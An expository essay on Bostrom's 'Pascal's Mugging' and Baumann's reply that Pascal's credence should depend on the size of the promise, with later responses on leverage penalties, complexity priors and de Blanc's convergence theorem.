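# Peter Baumann's "Counting on Numbers": a reply to Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging"

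## Bostrom's mugger and the rule of expected utility

In July 2009 the philosophy journal *Analysis* published *Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue by Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, followed directly by *Counting On Numbers*, a three-page reply by Peter Baumann of Swarthmore College. Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who talks the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger first gets Pascal to say how likely the mugger is to keep his promises, and only then says what he promises. Baumann (2009) replies that the trick depends on this order. How likely the mugger is to deliver depends on what he has promised, so Pascal should not assign one probability to every promise he might make.

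The puzzle is aimed at people who decide by expected utility, the standard rule in decision theory for choosing under uncertainty. To find an act's expected utility, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much you value it) by its probability, then add the products. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson work through a bet on a coin in which you receive $10 on heads and pay $1 on tails. If you value every dollar alike, taking the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected utility of 0. By this rule you should take the bet, even though you have a 50% chance of losing a dollar.

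Unlike a fair coin, a stranger's promise has no known odds, so a person calculating its expected utility has to use their own probability that the stranger will keep it. Philosophers call this a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim given what they know.

A utility function, which assigns the numbers to the outcomes, is bounded if there is an upper limit on what an outcome can be worth, and unbounded if for any amount of value some outcome is worth more. An unbounded function can still give every outcome a finite value, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists two separate sources of trouble for expected utility: a single outcome of infinite worth, and outcomes that are all finite but have no upper limit. Bostrom's mugger offers only finite outcomes.

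### The dialogue

The mugger threatens to shoot Pascal, then realizes he has forgotten his gun. He proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring him double its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the value. When asked how probable it is that the mugger will keep his promise, Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000.

Using that figure, the mugger offers Pascal 2,000 times the value of his wallet, which holds 10 livres. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 livres has an expected value of 20 livres, twice what Pascal would be giving up. But Pascal's estimate of 1 in 1,000 was for a deal that would bring him 100 livres. He thinks a repayment of 20,000 is much less likely, and doubts that the mugger even has that much money. He is right to refuse if his credence in repayment is below 1 in 2,000, which is reasonable when the debtor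 is an unarmed robber in an alley.

To get round this answer, the mugger promises Utility instead of money, so Pascal can no longer object that the man could not pay. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers that let him give Pascal any finite amount of Utility he chooses to promise. He points to his pale face and black clothes as evidence.

The mugger again asks Pascal for probabilities, in two steps. Pascal's credence that the mugger has the powers is one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. The mugger then asks how probable it is that he has the powers and will also use them to deliver on any promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal thinks that if the man really were an Operator, he could plausibly be right about this too, so he answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. This implies a 1-in-10 chance that a genuine Operator would keep his promise,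 whatever it was. The mugger has not yet promised any amount of Utility.

Only now does he make his offer. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, and Bostrom calls this quantity of good 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be an even deal, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ is 1 Util, exactly what Pascal pays. The mugger says he feels generous and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then:

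10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 Utils

Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics. He asks whether the bargain is legitimate for someone trying to be a good Christian, and the mugger assures him that it is foreign trade and will greatly help the orphans of the Seventh Dimension. Pascal mentions doubts about infinity. The mugger replies that nothing in the offer is infinite, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

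By Pascal's own figures, the chance that he has thrown away 10 livres is 9,999,999,999,999,999 in 10 quadrillion. Being more sceptical would not have helped him. Had he put the mugger's chance of delivering at 10⁻³⁰, a promise of 10³² happy days would have produced the same expected gain of 99 Utils. For any positive credence *p* that he names and sticks to, paying is the better choice if the mugger promises more than 1/*p* happy days.

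### The exits Bostrom closes

Bostrom has Pascal give up most of the usual reasons for refusing the mugger before the calculation begins. Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded and that it adds up happy days, with 2,000 of them twice as good as 1,000. If he had said instead that no future could be worth more than 10¹⁵ Utils to him, then at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ no promise could have an expected value above a tenth of a Util, and he would keep his wallet.

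He also rejects temporal discounting, which counts a good for less the later it comes. This concession matters more than it seems to, because 1,000 quadrillion days is about 2.7 quadrillion years, roughly 200,000 times the present age of the universe. Someone who discounted happiness by just 1 per cent a year would value that many happy days at only about 100 years' worth, or 36,500 Utils. At Pascal's odds, that has an expected value of less than four trillionths of a Util.

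Finally, he has no risk aversion. He gives no extra weight to the bad outcomes of a gamble, so he cannot turn this one down merely because he would almost certainly lose.

The mugger remarks that he does not strictly need Pascal to reject risk aversion and discounting, though it makes things easier. He seems to be right. He claims to be able to give any finite amount of Utility, and could offer to deliver it all tomorrow, when discounting would have little effect. If Pascal were moderately risk-averse, a bigger promise would in most cases still persuade him. The assumption of unbounded utility matters more, because with a low enough limit on what Pascal can value, the mugger could not promise enough to persuade him.

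### Finite stakes and Pascal's Wager

Bostrom's title alludes to Pascal's Wager, the historical Pascal's argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps towards belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the argument assumes that wagering for God has infinite utility if God exists, and that every other outcome has finite utility. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability, however small, ought to wager for God.

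Much of the criticism of this argument concerns infinity. Suppose you toss a coin to decide whether to wager for God. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright, and so does any other plan with some chance of ending in a wager for God. Hájek and Jackson also describe a conflict with the usual axioms of decision theory, which require that if you prefer salvation to $1, and $1 to nothing, then some gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good to you as the $1. If salvation is infinitely good, no such gamble exists, because even the smallest chance of salvation is better than the $1.

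None of this helps against the mugger, who assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite". Ordinary arithmetic applies to his offer, so if Pascal's credence were halved, the expected return would fall from 100 Utils to 50. But critics of the Wager have also long objected that there are many possible gods, who might reward quite different conduct, and this objection does carry over. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, similarly argue that Pascal may have equally good chances of vast rewards if he keeps his wallet, but that nobody has drawn his attention to them.

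The Wager's infinite reward works with any positive credence, so nobody needs to ask what the credence is. A finite promise has to be large enough for a particular credence, which is why the mugger goes to such trouble to get a number out of Pascal, the only person he has to persuade. Hájek and Jackson observe that the Wager could also run on finite values. It addresses a finite number of people, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would suffice even at that probability.

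### Where the name comes from

In a footnote, Bostrom credits the name "Pascal's Mugging" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, who used it in October 2007 on the blog Overcoming Bias. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stranger threatens that unless he gets five dollars, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for numbers too large to write out. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with that many layers. The stranger's number has four. Yudkowsky remarks that one could write a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1, multiply this fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3, and still have pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3.

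Yudkowsky wanted to know whether such a threat would take over the decisions of an AI that gave simpler hypotheses a higher probability. His post presents the case as a finite form of Pascal's Wager, as Bostrom's later paper does, but the two muggings differ in ways that matter for Baumann's reply. Yudkowsky's stranger threatens other people's lives, while Bostrom's mugger appeals mainly to Pascal's own happiness. Yudkowsky's stranger also states his number in the threat itself, and Bostrom added the step in which the mugger first asks for a probability.

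### The puzzle as an argument

Without the alley and the Seventh Dimension, Bostrom's case comes down to three premises:

1. Pascal ought to choose the act with the highest expected utility.
2. His utility function is unbounded.
3. His credence that the mugger will deliver is positive, and it stays put when the mugger names the promise.

If they are all true, Pascal ought to pay, because the mugger can always promise enough to make paying worthwhile, whatever credence Pascal gives him.

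Maximising expected utility with an unbounded utility function commits Pascal to fanaticism, the view that any positive probability of a good, however tiny, is better than a modest good for certain, provided the uncertain good is large enough. Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020), counts Bostrom's dialogue as a reductio ad absurdum of fanatical verdicts about a person's own good, meaning that the conclusion is so absurd that we should give up something that led to it. Fanaticism concerns what Pascal should prefer once the probabilities are settled, so it is not enough to make him hand over his wallet. The mugger also needs the probability that he will keep his promise to stay the same as he promises more.

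Baumann attacks that premise. Pascal himself denied it earlier in the evening, when he refused to apply his probability of 1 in 1,000 to a debt of 20,000 livres. Hiller and Hasan continue the dialogue in their paper, and their mugger grants that it might make sense for Pascal to lower his probability once he hears the promise. Bostrom's Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion before he hears the promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and he never reconsiders it afterward.

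## Baumann's argument that the probability depends on the promise

Baumann begins his reply with what he calls The Very Simple Game. You name a number, then he names one, and he wins if his is higher. Otherwise you win. He remarks that few people would play if they had to go first, but many would if they were guaranteed to go second. The first player has no good move because there is no highest number.

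His next game adds some arithmetic. You name a number *n*, he names a number *m*, and he wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. If you say 1,000, he can say 1,001 and win, because the product is 1.001. For positive numbers, *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1 exactly when *m* is greater than *n*, so this is the same as the first game, and Baumann calls it Still The Very Simple Game.

The third, Looks Like A Tricky Game, is a choice between two acts whose outcomes have probabilities and utilities. In the mugging, Pascal can hand over his wallet or keep it. If his credence is 1/*n* and the mugger promises *m* happy days, paying has an expected gain of *m* × 1/*n* − 1 Utils, so he should pay if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. The expected utility calculation in Bostrom's dialogue therefore has the same winning condition as Still The Very Simple Game. Pascal goes first with *n* = 10¹⁶, the mugger answers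 with *m* = 10¹⁸, and *m* × 1/*n* is 100.

Baumann then applies this to the dialogue, where the mugger names the reward only after Pascal has fixed the probability. He argues that Pascal should not have agreed to this order, which is safe only if the probability that the mugger keeps his promise is the same whatever he promises. Baumann calls such a payoff-independent probability "extremely implausible". He adds in a footnote that Bostrom's own Pascal treats the probability as dependent on the payoff when he considers the 20,000 livres.

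### What Pascal gives away by going first

Pascal could have spoken first without harm if he had given the mugger a rule instead of a number. The rule might assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a promise of 100 livres, a much lower one to a promise of 20,000, and still lower ones to larger promises. The mugger could then look for a promise whose expected value was greater than the wallet's, but he might not find one. So Pascal's mistake was not quite that he spoke first, although the games make it look that way.

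Speaking second does not protect Pascal by itself either. In Yudkowsky's case the stranger states his number first, and the case is still a puzzle. The second player in The Very Simple Game can name any number he likes because he only wants to win. Pascal's credence, however, is supposed to be his honest opinion of how likely the mugger is to deliver. If he hears a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days and announces a credence of 10⁻¹⁹ only because that figure lets him keep his wallet, he is working backwards from the answer he wants. He needs some reason to think that a mugger who promises 10¹⁸ days is less likely to deliver than one who promises ten.

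The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging and the order of quantification* makes a point close to Baumann's in logical notation. Its mugger claims to control the simulation Pascal lives in, and threatens him with a large loss of utility unless he gives up 5 utils now. Pascal suggests a probability of 1/10, then protests that he made it up on the spot and the real figure is much lower. The mugger answers that the figure does not matter, because he can make the threat large enough for any probability above zero. The post writes his claim as ∀P∃X[|−P·X| > |−5|], meaning that for every probability P, there is a loss X that makes P times X more than 5. The post objects that P cannot come before X, because P should be a function of X.

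For any fixed P above zero, the mugger's formula is true because he can always make the threat large enough, just as Bostrom's mugger can always promise enough. But if P depends on X, there may be no threat that works. Suppose Pascal's credence in a threat to take X utils were always 1/X. His expected loss would then be 1 util however large the threat, and he would never give up 5 utils to avoid it. Whether his credence should behave this way is a question about evidence that the notation doesn't settle.

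### Branwen's case against naming a probability first

Baumann mostly asserts, rather than argues, that a payoff-independent probability is implausible. The writer Gwern Branwen noticed the missing argument and tried to supply it. Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's mugging* (2009) divides the puzzle into two problems: a flaw in how the agent forms beliefs, and how to handle events that have a low probability and a high payoff. Pascal's readiness to name a probability in advance is part of the first problem, and Branwen has offered more than one argument that Pascal should have refused to name one.

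One of them relies on the number of possible promises, which is infinite because the mugger could promise any number of happy days. Branwen argues that if Pascal gives each promise a positive probability, the probabilities must add up to either 1 or infinity.

This is a mistake about infinite series. The series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1, but without the first term it adds up to 1/2, and by scaling the terms you can get any positive sum. The probabilities of keeping different promises also don't have to add up to 1. Probabilities must do so when exactly one of the possibilities will come true, as with the six faces of a die, but "He would keep a promise of 10 days" and "he would keep a promise of 20 days" can both be true. Someone can reasonably be 99% sure of each of a thousand facts, even though those probabilities add up to 990. Similarly, Pascal could give each promise a probability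 of 10⁻¹⁶ of being kept, and the infinite total would not be a problem.

A similar claim does hold for the probability that the mugger *makes* a given promise. If he makes only one, the probabilities that he makes each possible promise cannot add up to more than 1, so they must become very small for most of the larger numbers. But this does not tell Pascal how likely the mugger is to keep the promise he makes.

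Branwen also argues from a broader version of the mugger's question, in which the mugger asks how likely it is that anything he says is true. The mugger might then make a statement about Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing used to show that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Or he might make one about Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops, whose digits no program can compute beyond a certain point. Branwen thinks these examples strengthen Baumann's case because they show the mugger hiding infinities and undecidable questions in a request that looks innocent.

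They do cause trouble for an ideal reasoner who is supposed to calculate every probability exactly, but they help Baumann much less. People can have credences about mathematical statements they cannot settle, and many mathematicians were confident of Fermat's Last Theorem long before anyone proved it. Bostrom's mugger also promises happy days and makes no claims about Omega. Pascal needs the probability that the mugger delivers to get smaller as the promise gets larger, and this would not follow even if that probability were impossible to calculate.

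### One power for every promise

The footnote about money supports Baumann better than either of these arguments. Pascal is right about money because many people who can pay 100 livres cannot pay 20,000, so his credence that the mugger has the means should fall as the debt grows. The mugger's motives also become harder to believe, since a man with 20,000 livres to spare has little reason to rob people of ten livres.

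Neither doubt applies easily to the mugger's magic, which is supposed to be a single power that can deliver any finite amount. Another LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, makes this objection to Baumann by name. It argues that the mugger would use the same magic to procure whatever quantity of utility he promised, so our belief should depend on the probability that he has magic, not on how much he promises. The post concludes that Baumann's solution is false.

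Let U be the hypothesis that the mugger can and will deliver anything he promises, whether ten happy days or 10¹⁸, and let *q* be Pascal's credence in U before he hears the promise. Unless hearing the promise changes his credence in U, his credence that the mugger will deliver is at least *q*, however large the promise. So *q* is a positive lower bound on the probability of delivery, and the mugger wins, as before, with any promise above 1/*q* Utils.

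Even if Baumann is right that the probability depends on the promise, Pascal could still lose his wallet. Suppose Pascal also gives a credence of 10⁻¹² to the mugger having a lesser power that can grant up to a thousand happy days. His credence that the mugger will deliver is then about 10⁻¹² for a promise of a thousand days and 10⁻¹⁶ for anything bigger. The probability therefore depends on the payoff, but it stops falling at 10⁻¹⁶, so a promise of 10¹⁸ days still has an expected value of 100 Utils. To show that Pascal should keep his wallet, Baumann needs the stronger claim that the probability keeps falling as the promise grows.

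Pascal might try to avoid the lower bound by claiming that his number was an average. Before you hear a stranger's promise, you can reasonably estimate the chance that he will keep it by averaging over the promises you expect to hear. Suppose Pascal thought the mugger was equally likely to promise 10 days or 10¹⁸ days, and gave him a 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping the small promise and a 10⁻²⁰ chance of keeping the large one. The average would be very close to 10⁻¹⁶. Once Pascal heard the larger promise, he would drop the average, just as an insurer stops using the accident rate for all drivers when it learns that a customer is 18. With a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being kept, the promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth only a hundredth of a Util.

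This would be a good answer to a less careful mugger. But Bostrom's mugger asked about any promise, however extravagant, so Pascal cannot say that he had mostly small promises in mind.

The second half of Pascal's estimate is a more promising target. The LessWrong post is about whether the mugger has magic, which Pascal put at 10⁻¹⁵. He separately gave a 1-in-10 chance that a genuine Operator would keep his word. Someone able to give any amount of happiness need not be as willing to give 1,000 quadrillion days of it as ten. If Pascal had thought that fewer than 1 in 1,000 genuine Operators would honour so large a promise, his credence in delivery would have been below 10⁻¹⁸, and he would have kept his wallet. But it is hard to say why an Operator should be so much less willing. A man who owes 20,000 livres has a reason to default that he would not have if he owed 100, but if the Operator's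 power is unlimited, the larger gift may be no harder for him to give than the smaller one.

Pascal could also remove this lower bound by giving U a credence of exactly zero. But ordinary updating multiplies a credence by some factor when new evidence comes in, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Pascal would have to keep giving U no chance even if the mugger spent the next thousand years keeping every promise he made. Pascal would also still have to consider powers that are very large but limited. His credence in these could fall towards zero as the powers get larger, with no lower bound above zero, but the mugger can still exploit him if it falls slowly.

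### The size of the promise as evidence

The best reply on Baumann's behalf questions the words "unless hearing the promise changes Pascal's mind". A promise is something the mugger does, so it can be evidence about what sort of man he is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives Pascal's credence in U after he hears a promise of *x* Utils:

P(U | promises *x*) = *q* × P(promises *x* | U) / P(promises *x*)

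The vertical bar means "given that". The fraction on the right is the probability that the mugger would promise *x* if U were true, divided by the overall probability that he would promise *x*. Since *q* is so small, nearly all of the overall probability comes from the possibility that he is a fraud. The fraction is therefore roughly the probability that a genuine, honest Operator would make this promise, divided by the probability that a fraud would.

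If a genuine Operator and a fraud are equally likely to make the promise, the fraction is 1 and Pascal's credence doesn't change. Suppose instead that a genuine Operator would promise 10¹⁸ happy days one time in a million, and a fraud one time in a thousand. The fraction is then 1/1,000, and Pascal's credence in U falls from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁹. Leaving aside Operators with lesser powers, the promise now has an expected value of a tenth of a Util, which is less than his wallet is worth to him. A promise of 10¹⁸ days breaks even at a credence of 10⁻¹⁸, so Pascal should keep his wallet if hearing the number cuts his credence more than a hundredfold.

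Pascal has some reason to lower his probability when he hears the promise. A fraud can promise any number of happy days because he doesn't intend to deliver them, and once he has heard the figure 10⁻¹⁶ he knows he has to promise more than 10¹⁶, so Pascal should expect an enormous number from him. But an honest Operator who wants the wallet has heard the same figure, and he also has to promise more than 10¹⁶ days to persuade Pascal. If his power is unlimited, he can easily keep that promise. Pascal might reasonably doubt that a being with such powers would be in an alley asking for 10 livres, but he already knew about the alley and the forgotten gun when he gave his estimate, so he cannot count them against the mugger again. The only new evidence is the number, and it is not obvious that the number alone makes U a hundred times less likely.

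Even a hundredfold cut in Pascal's credence would save him only from this particular offer. The mugger could raise it to 10²⁰ days, and Pascal's original credence would then have to fall more than ten-thousandfold. At 10³⁰ days, it would have to fall by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. The fraction in Bayes' theorem must keep falling as *x* grows, and quickly enough to keep up with the promises. This argument therefore needs a claim about how honest Operators and frauds differ in their choice of numbers, however large the numbers get. Baumann does not argue for any such claim. His paper shows the much weaker claim that Pascal should not assume a constant probability.

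It also matters how well Pascal can judge numbers like these. Russell, in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue called *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, discusses the danger of misjudging very small probabilities, such as 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹. In everyday life both mean "no chance", and nobody has practice telling them apart. But if the mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days, Pascal's expected gain from paying is 99 Utils if the probability is 10⁻¹⁶, while he can expect to lose 0.9 Utils if it is 10⁻¹⁹.

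Under expected utility, Pascal's uncertainty about which figure is right favours handing over his wallet. If he thinks 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹ are equally likely to be right, his overall credence is their average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the promise is worth about 50 Utils to him. Even if the argument from the size of the promise has almost convinced him, so that he is 99% confident in 10⁻¹⁹ and gives only a 1% chance to 10⁻¹⁶, the promise is still worth about 1.1 Utils, and he should pay.

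## How fast the probability must fall, and whether a machine's would

Pascal could follow Baumann's advice, let his credence fall towards zero as the promised reward grows, and still hand over his wallet. The expected value of the promise depends on whether his credence falls faster than the reward grows.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will deliver 10 Utils, and that for larger promises of *x* Utils the probability falls in proportion to 1/√*x*, 1/*x* or 1/*x*². Pascal multiplies the probability by *x* to get the promise's expected value in Utils, then compares it with the 1 Util his wallet is worth to him.

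| Promise (Utils) | Value if probability falls as 1/√*x* | Value if it falls as 1/*x* | Value if it falls as 1/*x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |

With the 1/√*x* rule, the probability has no positive lower bound, yet Pascal should pay for any promise above 100,000 Utils. With the 1/*x* rule, every promise has the same expected value, so whether he should pay depends on the probability he first assigns. If he had given the mugger a 1-in-5 chance of delivering 10 Utils, every promise would be worth 2 Utils and he should accept any of them. Only the 1/*x*² rule makes larger promises less attractive.

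If Pascal is unsure how fast the probability falls, the slowest rate he takes seriously will decide the matter once the promise is large enough. Suppose he is 99% confident in 1/*x*² and gives 1/√*x* only a 1% chance. Under 1/√*x*, a promise of 10,000 Utils is worth 100 Utils, and 1% of that is 1 Util, the value of his wallet. Any bigger promise is worth more than the wallet. So he needs a reason good enough to rule out every rate slower than 1/*x*.

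### A rule instead of a number

Hiller and Hasan have their Pascal try a rule of this kind. He refuses to name any odds before he hears the reward, so the mugger asks him for a function that gives the probability of delivery for each number of days of bliss, *x*. Pascal offers:

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

This puts the chance of a single day at about one in a billion. For large *x* the probability falls as 1/*x*, and no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day, so Pascal is safe against a mugger who names one number.

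The mugger then asks what the deal is worth before he has named a number of days. To work this out, Pascal also needs the probability that the mugger will make each promise. He guesses 1/2ˣ for a promise of x days, so a half for one day, a quarter for two, and so on. Averaged over all the promises, the deal is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁹ days (the paper prints 10⁻⁹), so Pascal still keeps his wallet.

At this point the mugger's Boss appears. For a promise of *x* days, the mugger explains, 2ˣ others like him are silently promising Pascal the same. If each of them is as likely to deliver as the first, the 2ˣ muggers cancel out the 1/2ˣ, and the value of the deal becomes:

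1/(10⁶ × 1,001) + 2/(10⁶ × 1,002) + 3/(10⁶ × 1,003) + ...

There are infinitely many terms, and they rise towards one millionth, so the total grows without limit. Pascal gives the story about the Boss a chance of only one in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing every term by 10¹⁸ doesn't make the sum finite.

Pascal tries a steeper function, with 2ˣ in place of *x*. This works, bringing the total down to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ days even if the story about the Boss is certain. The mugger objects that the new function is ad hoc, since Pascal was content with the old one until it implied that he should pay. Pascal admits that he has no clear idea what the function should look like, apart from wanting to avoid an infinite sum.

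Hiller and Hasan's Pascal now sees four options, all bad. He can give a probability with a positive lower bound, and the mugger will promise a reward large enough to outweigh it. He can let the probability fall only as fast as the rewards rise, and the Boss will make the sum infinite. He can make it fall exponentially faster and keep revising it as the mugger adds to his story, but he has no independent reason to do so. Or he can refuse to give probabilities at all, but then he must explain why he gives them for anything else.

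The Boss's trick works only because Pascal's first function depended on how many days one mugger promised. The Boss left that number unchanged and raised the total at stake from *x* days to *x* × 2ˣ days. If Pascal had applied the same function to the total, no number of extra muggers could have made the deal worth more than a millionth of a day, and he would never have had to revise the function. He would still need a reason to believe that the probability falls in proportion to the total at stake, and the charge of being ad hoc is fair on this point.

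### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan don't supply that reason. In their dialogue, a Mysterious Stranger asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal refuses, and that someone else in the alley then gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. Pascal thinks this is no less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so the two possibilities cancel out and he keeps his 10 livres. This "many muggers" defence doesn't allow him to ignore small probabilities in general. He should still count the tiny chance that a frivolous drive will make climate change worse, because there is no equal chance that staying at home will do the same harm.

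The weak point is the assumption that the two sides balance. At Pascal's original odds, the mugger's 10¹⁸ days are worth 100 Utils, so a matching reward for refusing is also worth 100. Paying is better if the mugger is just over 1% more likely to deliver than his imagined rival. If he promises 10³⁰ days at the same odds, an advantage of one part in 100 trillion is enough. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, argues that we have no reason to expect an exact balance. Even if the two possibilities started out equally likely, hearing the stranger promise one of them would shift the odds at least slightly.

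Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's request may count against him, because a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. That may well be right, but then Pascal is relying on evidence about this mugger rather than on the symmetry.

### Why great influence might be improbable

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a reason for the probability to fall as the stakes rise that doesn't depend on wanting to keep the money. Suppose a stranger tells you that the fate of *N* people depends on what you do next. If anyone is in that position, there are at least *N* people whose fate someone else decides, and very few who do the deciding. If you were equally likely to be any of them, your chance of being the one who decides would be about 1 in *N*. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. He allows for several people sharing the responsibility, which multiplies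 the chance by about 100, but the probability still falls as 1/*N*.

Hanson's argument fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's, because Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal happy days of his own, and Pascal's decision doesn't determine what happens to anyone else. Pascal could try to adapt the argument by counting days instead of people. If he is going to live 10¹⁸ happy days, only a tiny fraction of his days come before the decision that brings them about, and he should be surprised to find himself on one of those early days. But he would have to treat today as a random draw from his own life, which is more disputable than treating himself as a random person.

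Yudkowsky mainly objects that the penalty can make an agent unable to learn. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by a googol zeros, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. You refuse because the probability that he is honest is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows you the button he would press. You still have to refuse, because you would need evidence a googolplex times more likely if he is honest than if he isn't, and no human brain could take in evidence that strong. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the experience than that he was honest.

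The leverage penalty also causes trouble in ordinary science. In an example from the same post, a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data. If the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and we could prevent this by destroying ourselves. An agent that applies the leverage penalty would have to reject the equations because they imply that we could affect too many people.

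Yudkowsky also gives a partial reply. At smaller stakes the penalty is easy to overcome. If humanity's choices affect 10⁸⁰ lives, he puts the prior probability of being in humanity's position at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room supplies far more. At enormous stakes the agent will not believe the mugger, but it may still act sensibly. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely given that the mugger is honest, the probability that he is honest rises from 1/*N* to about 10⁹/*N*. With *N* lives at stake, the expected value is about a billion lives, so the agent hands over the five dollars. Because *N* cancels out, the decision depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of *N*.

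Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious", since the agent pays while almost certain that it is being cheated. He says he himself would stop and reconsider his prior if the sky opened. His imaginary mugger replies that if such evidence would make Pascal take the claim seriously, and Pascal has some chance of seeing it, the probability he gives the claim now can't be so tiny. Yudkowsky accepts that his position is incoherent and blames his limited computing power. This answer may be tolerable for a person, but it is less helpful to someone who has to write the prior into a machine, and Yudkowsky concedes that this part of his proposal is underspecified.

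*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends penalties of this kind more directly. The obvious objection is that they are motivated reasoning, since we would be disbelieving something because we dislike what would follow from it. The post replies that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is similar. We cannot justify it from experience without assuming it, and we adopt it because we could not learn anything otherwise. The comparison is limited because learning from experience requires some preference among hypotheses but does not require a penalty on large payoffs, and people who reject the penalty have other ways to refuse the mugger.

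### Enormous numbers with short descriptions

Yudkowsky's 2007 post was about an AI that applies Occam's razor literally. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had expressed the razor as a rule for assigning probabilities before any evidence, under which hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe are more probable. Each extra bit of program halves the probability, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at about one in a million.

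This complexity prior penalises long descriptions, but some very large numbers have short ones. A small program can compute 3↑↑↑3, Yudkowsky's tower of exponents, while most hundred-digit numbers have no description much shorter than their digits, which take about 330 bits. The prior can therefore give a higher probability to a promise of 3↑↑↑3 happy days than to a promise of some particular hundred-digit number of them. Baumann's premise is true of this agent, because the probability depends on the promise. But Pascal needs the probability to fall steadily as the promise gets bigger, and under this prior it doesn't.

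Bostrom's own figure is too small to cause this problem. A hypothesis that takes more than 60 bits to describe has a prior below 10⁻¹⁸, and a full description of the mugger's world, powers and motives would surely take more than that. Yudkowsky says he would happily give a random stranger less than a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance of having such powers. To outweigh so low a prior, the mugger needs a number like a googolplex, which he can describe in a few words.

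Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason in this way could not dismiss the mugger as a person would. It would calculate the tiny probabilities, multiply them by the vast stakes and act on the result, even if this meant neglecting everything on Earth. Its programmers could not count on it to notice that the answer was absurd unless they had given it a standard for judging absurdity.

### An agent that needs no mugger

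Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for such an agent the problem goes beyond bad decisions. He treats the environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns another. The input is the agent's action, and the output is what happens. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem has two conditions:

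1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen so far. There is also a computable rule that takes the number of any program computing such a function, in a list of all programs, and returns a positive lower limit on that function's probability.
2. The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as great as that of some unbounded computable function.

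If both hold, the expected utility of every untried input is an infinite sum that does not converge to a finite value. A computable utility function therefore gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof uses a sequence B(*n*), the largest output that any of the programs numbered up to *n* produces on the input under consideration. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc then builds a sequence of hypotheses that all match the agent's past observations but predict outcomes whose utilities are at least as large as B in absolute value. The first condition prevents the hypotheses' probabilities from shrinking fast enough to offset this growth. The probability times the utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value infinitely often, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

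A complexity prior meets the first condition, because the length of a program sets a lower limit on the probability of whatever it computes. Priors that give long programs much lower probabilities also meet it, as long as a program can still calculate the limit. Hiller and Hasan's steeper function saved Pascal because it made the probability fall faster as the reward grew, and making the probability fall faster as the program gets longer doesn't have the same effect.

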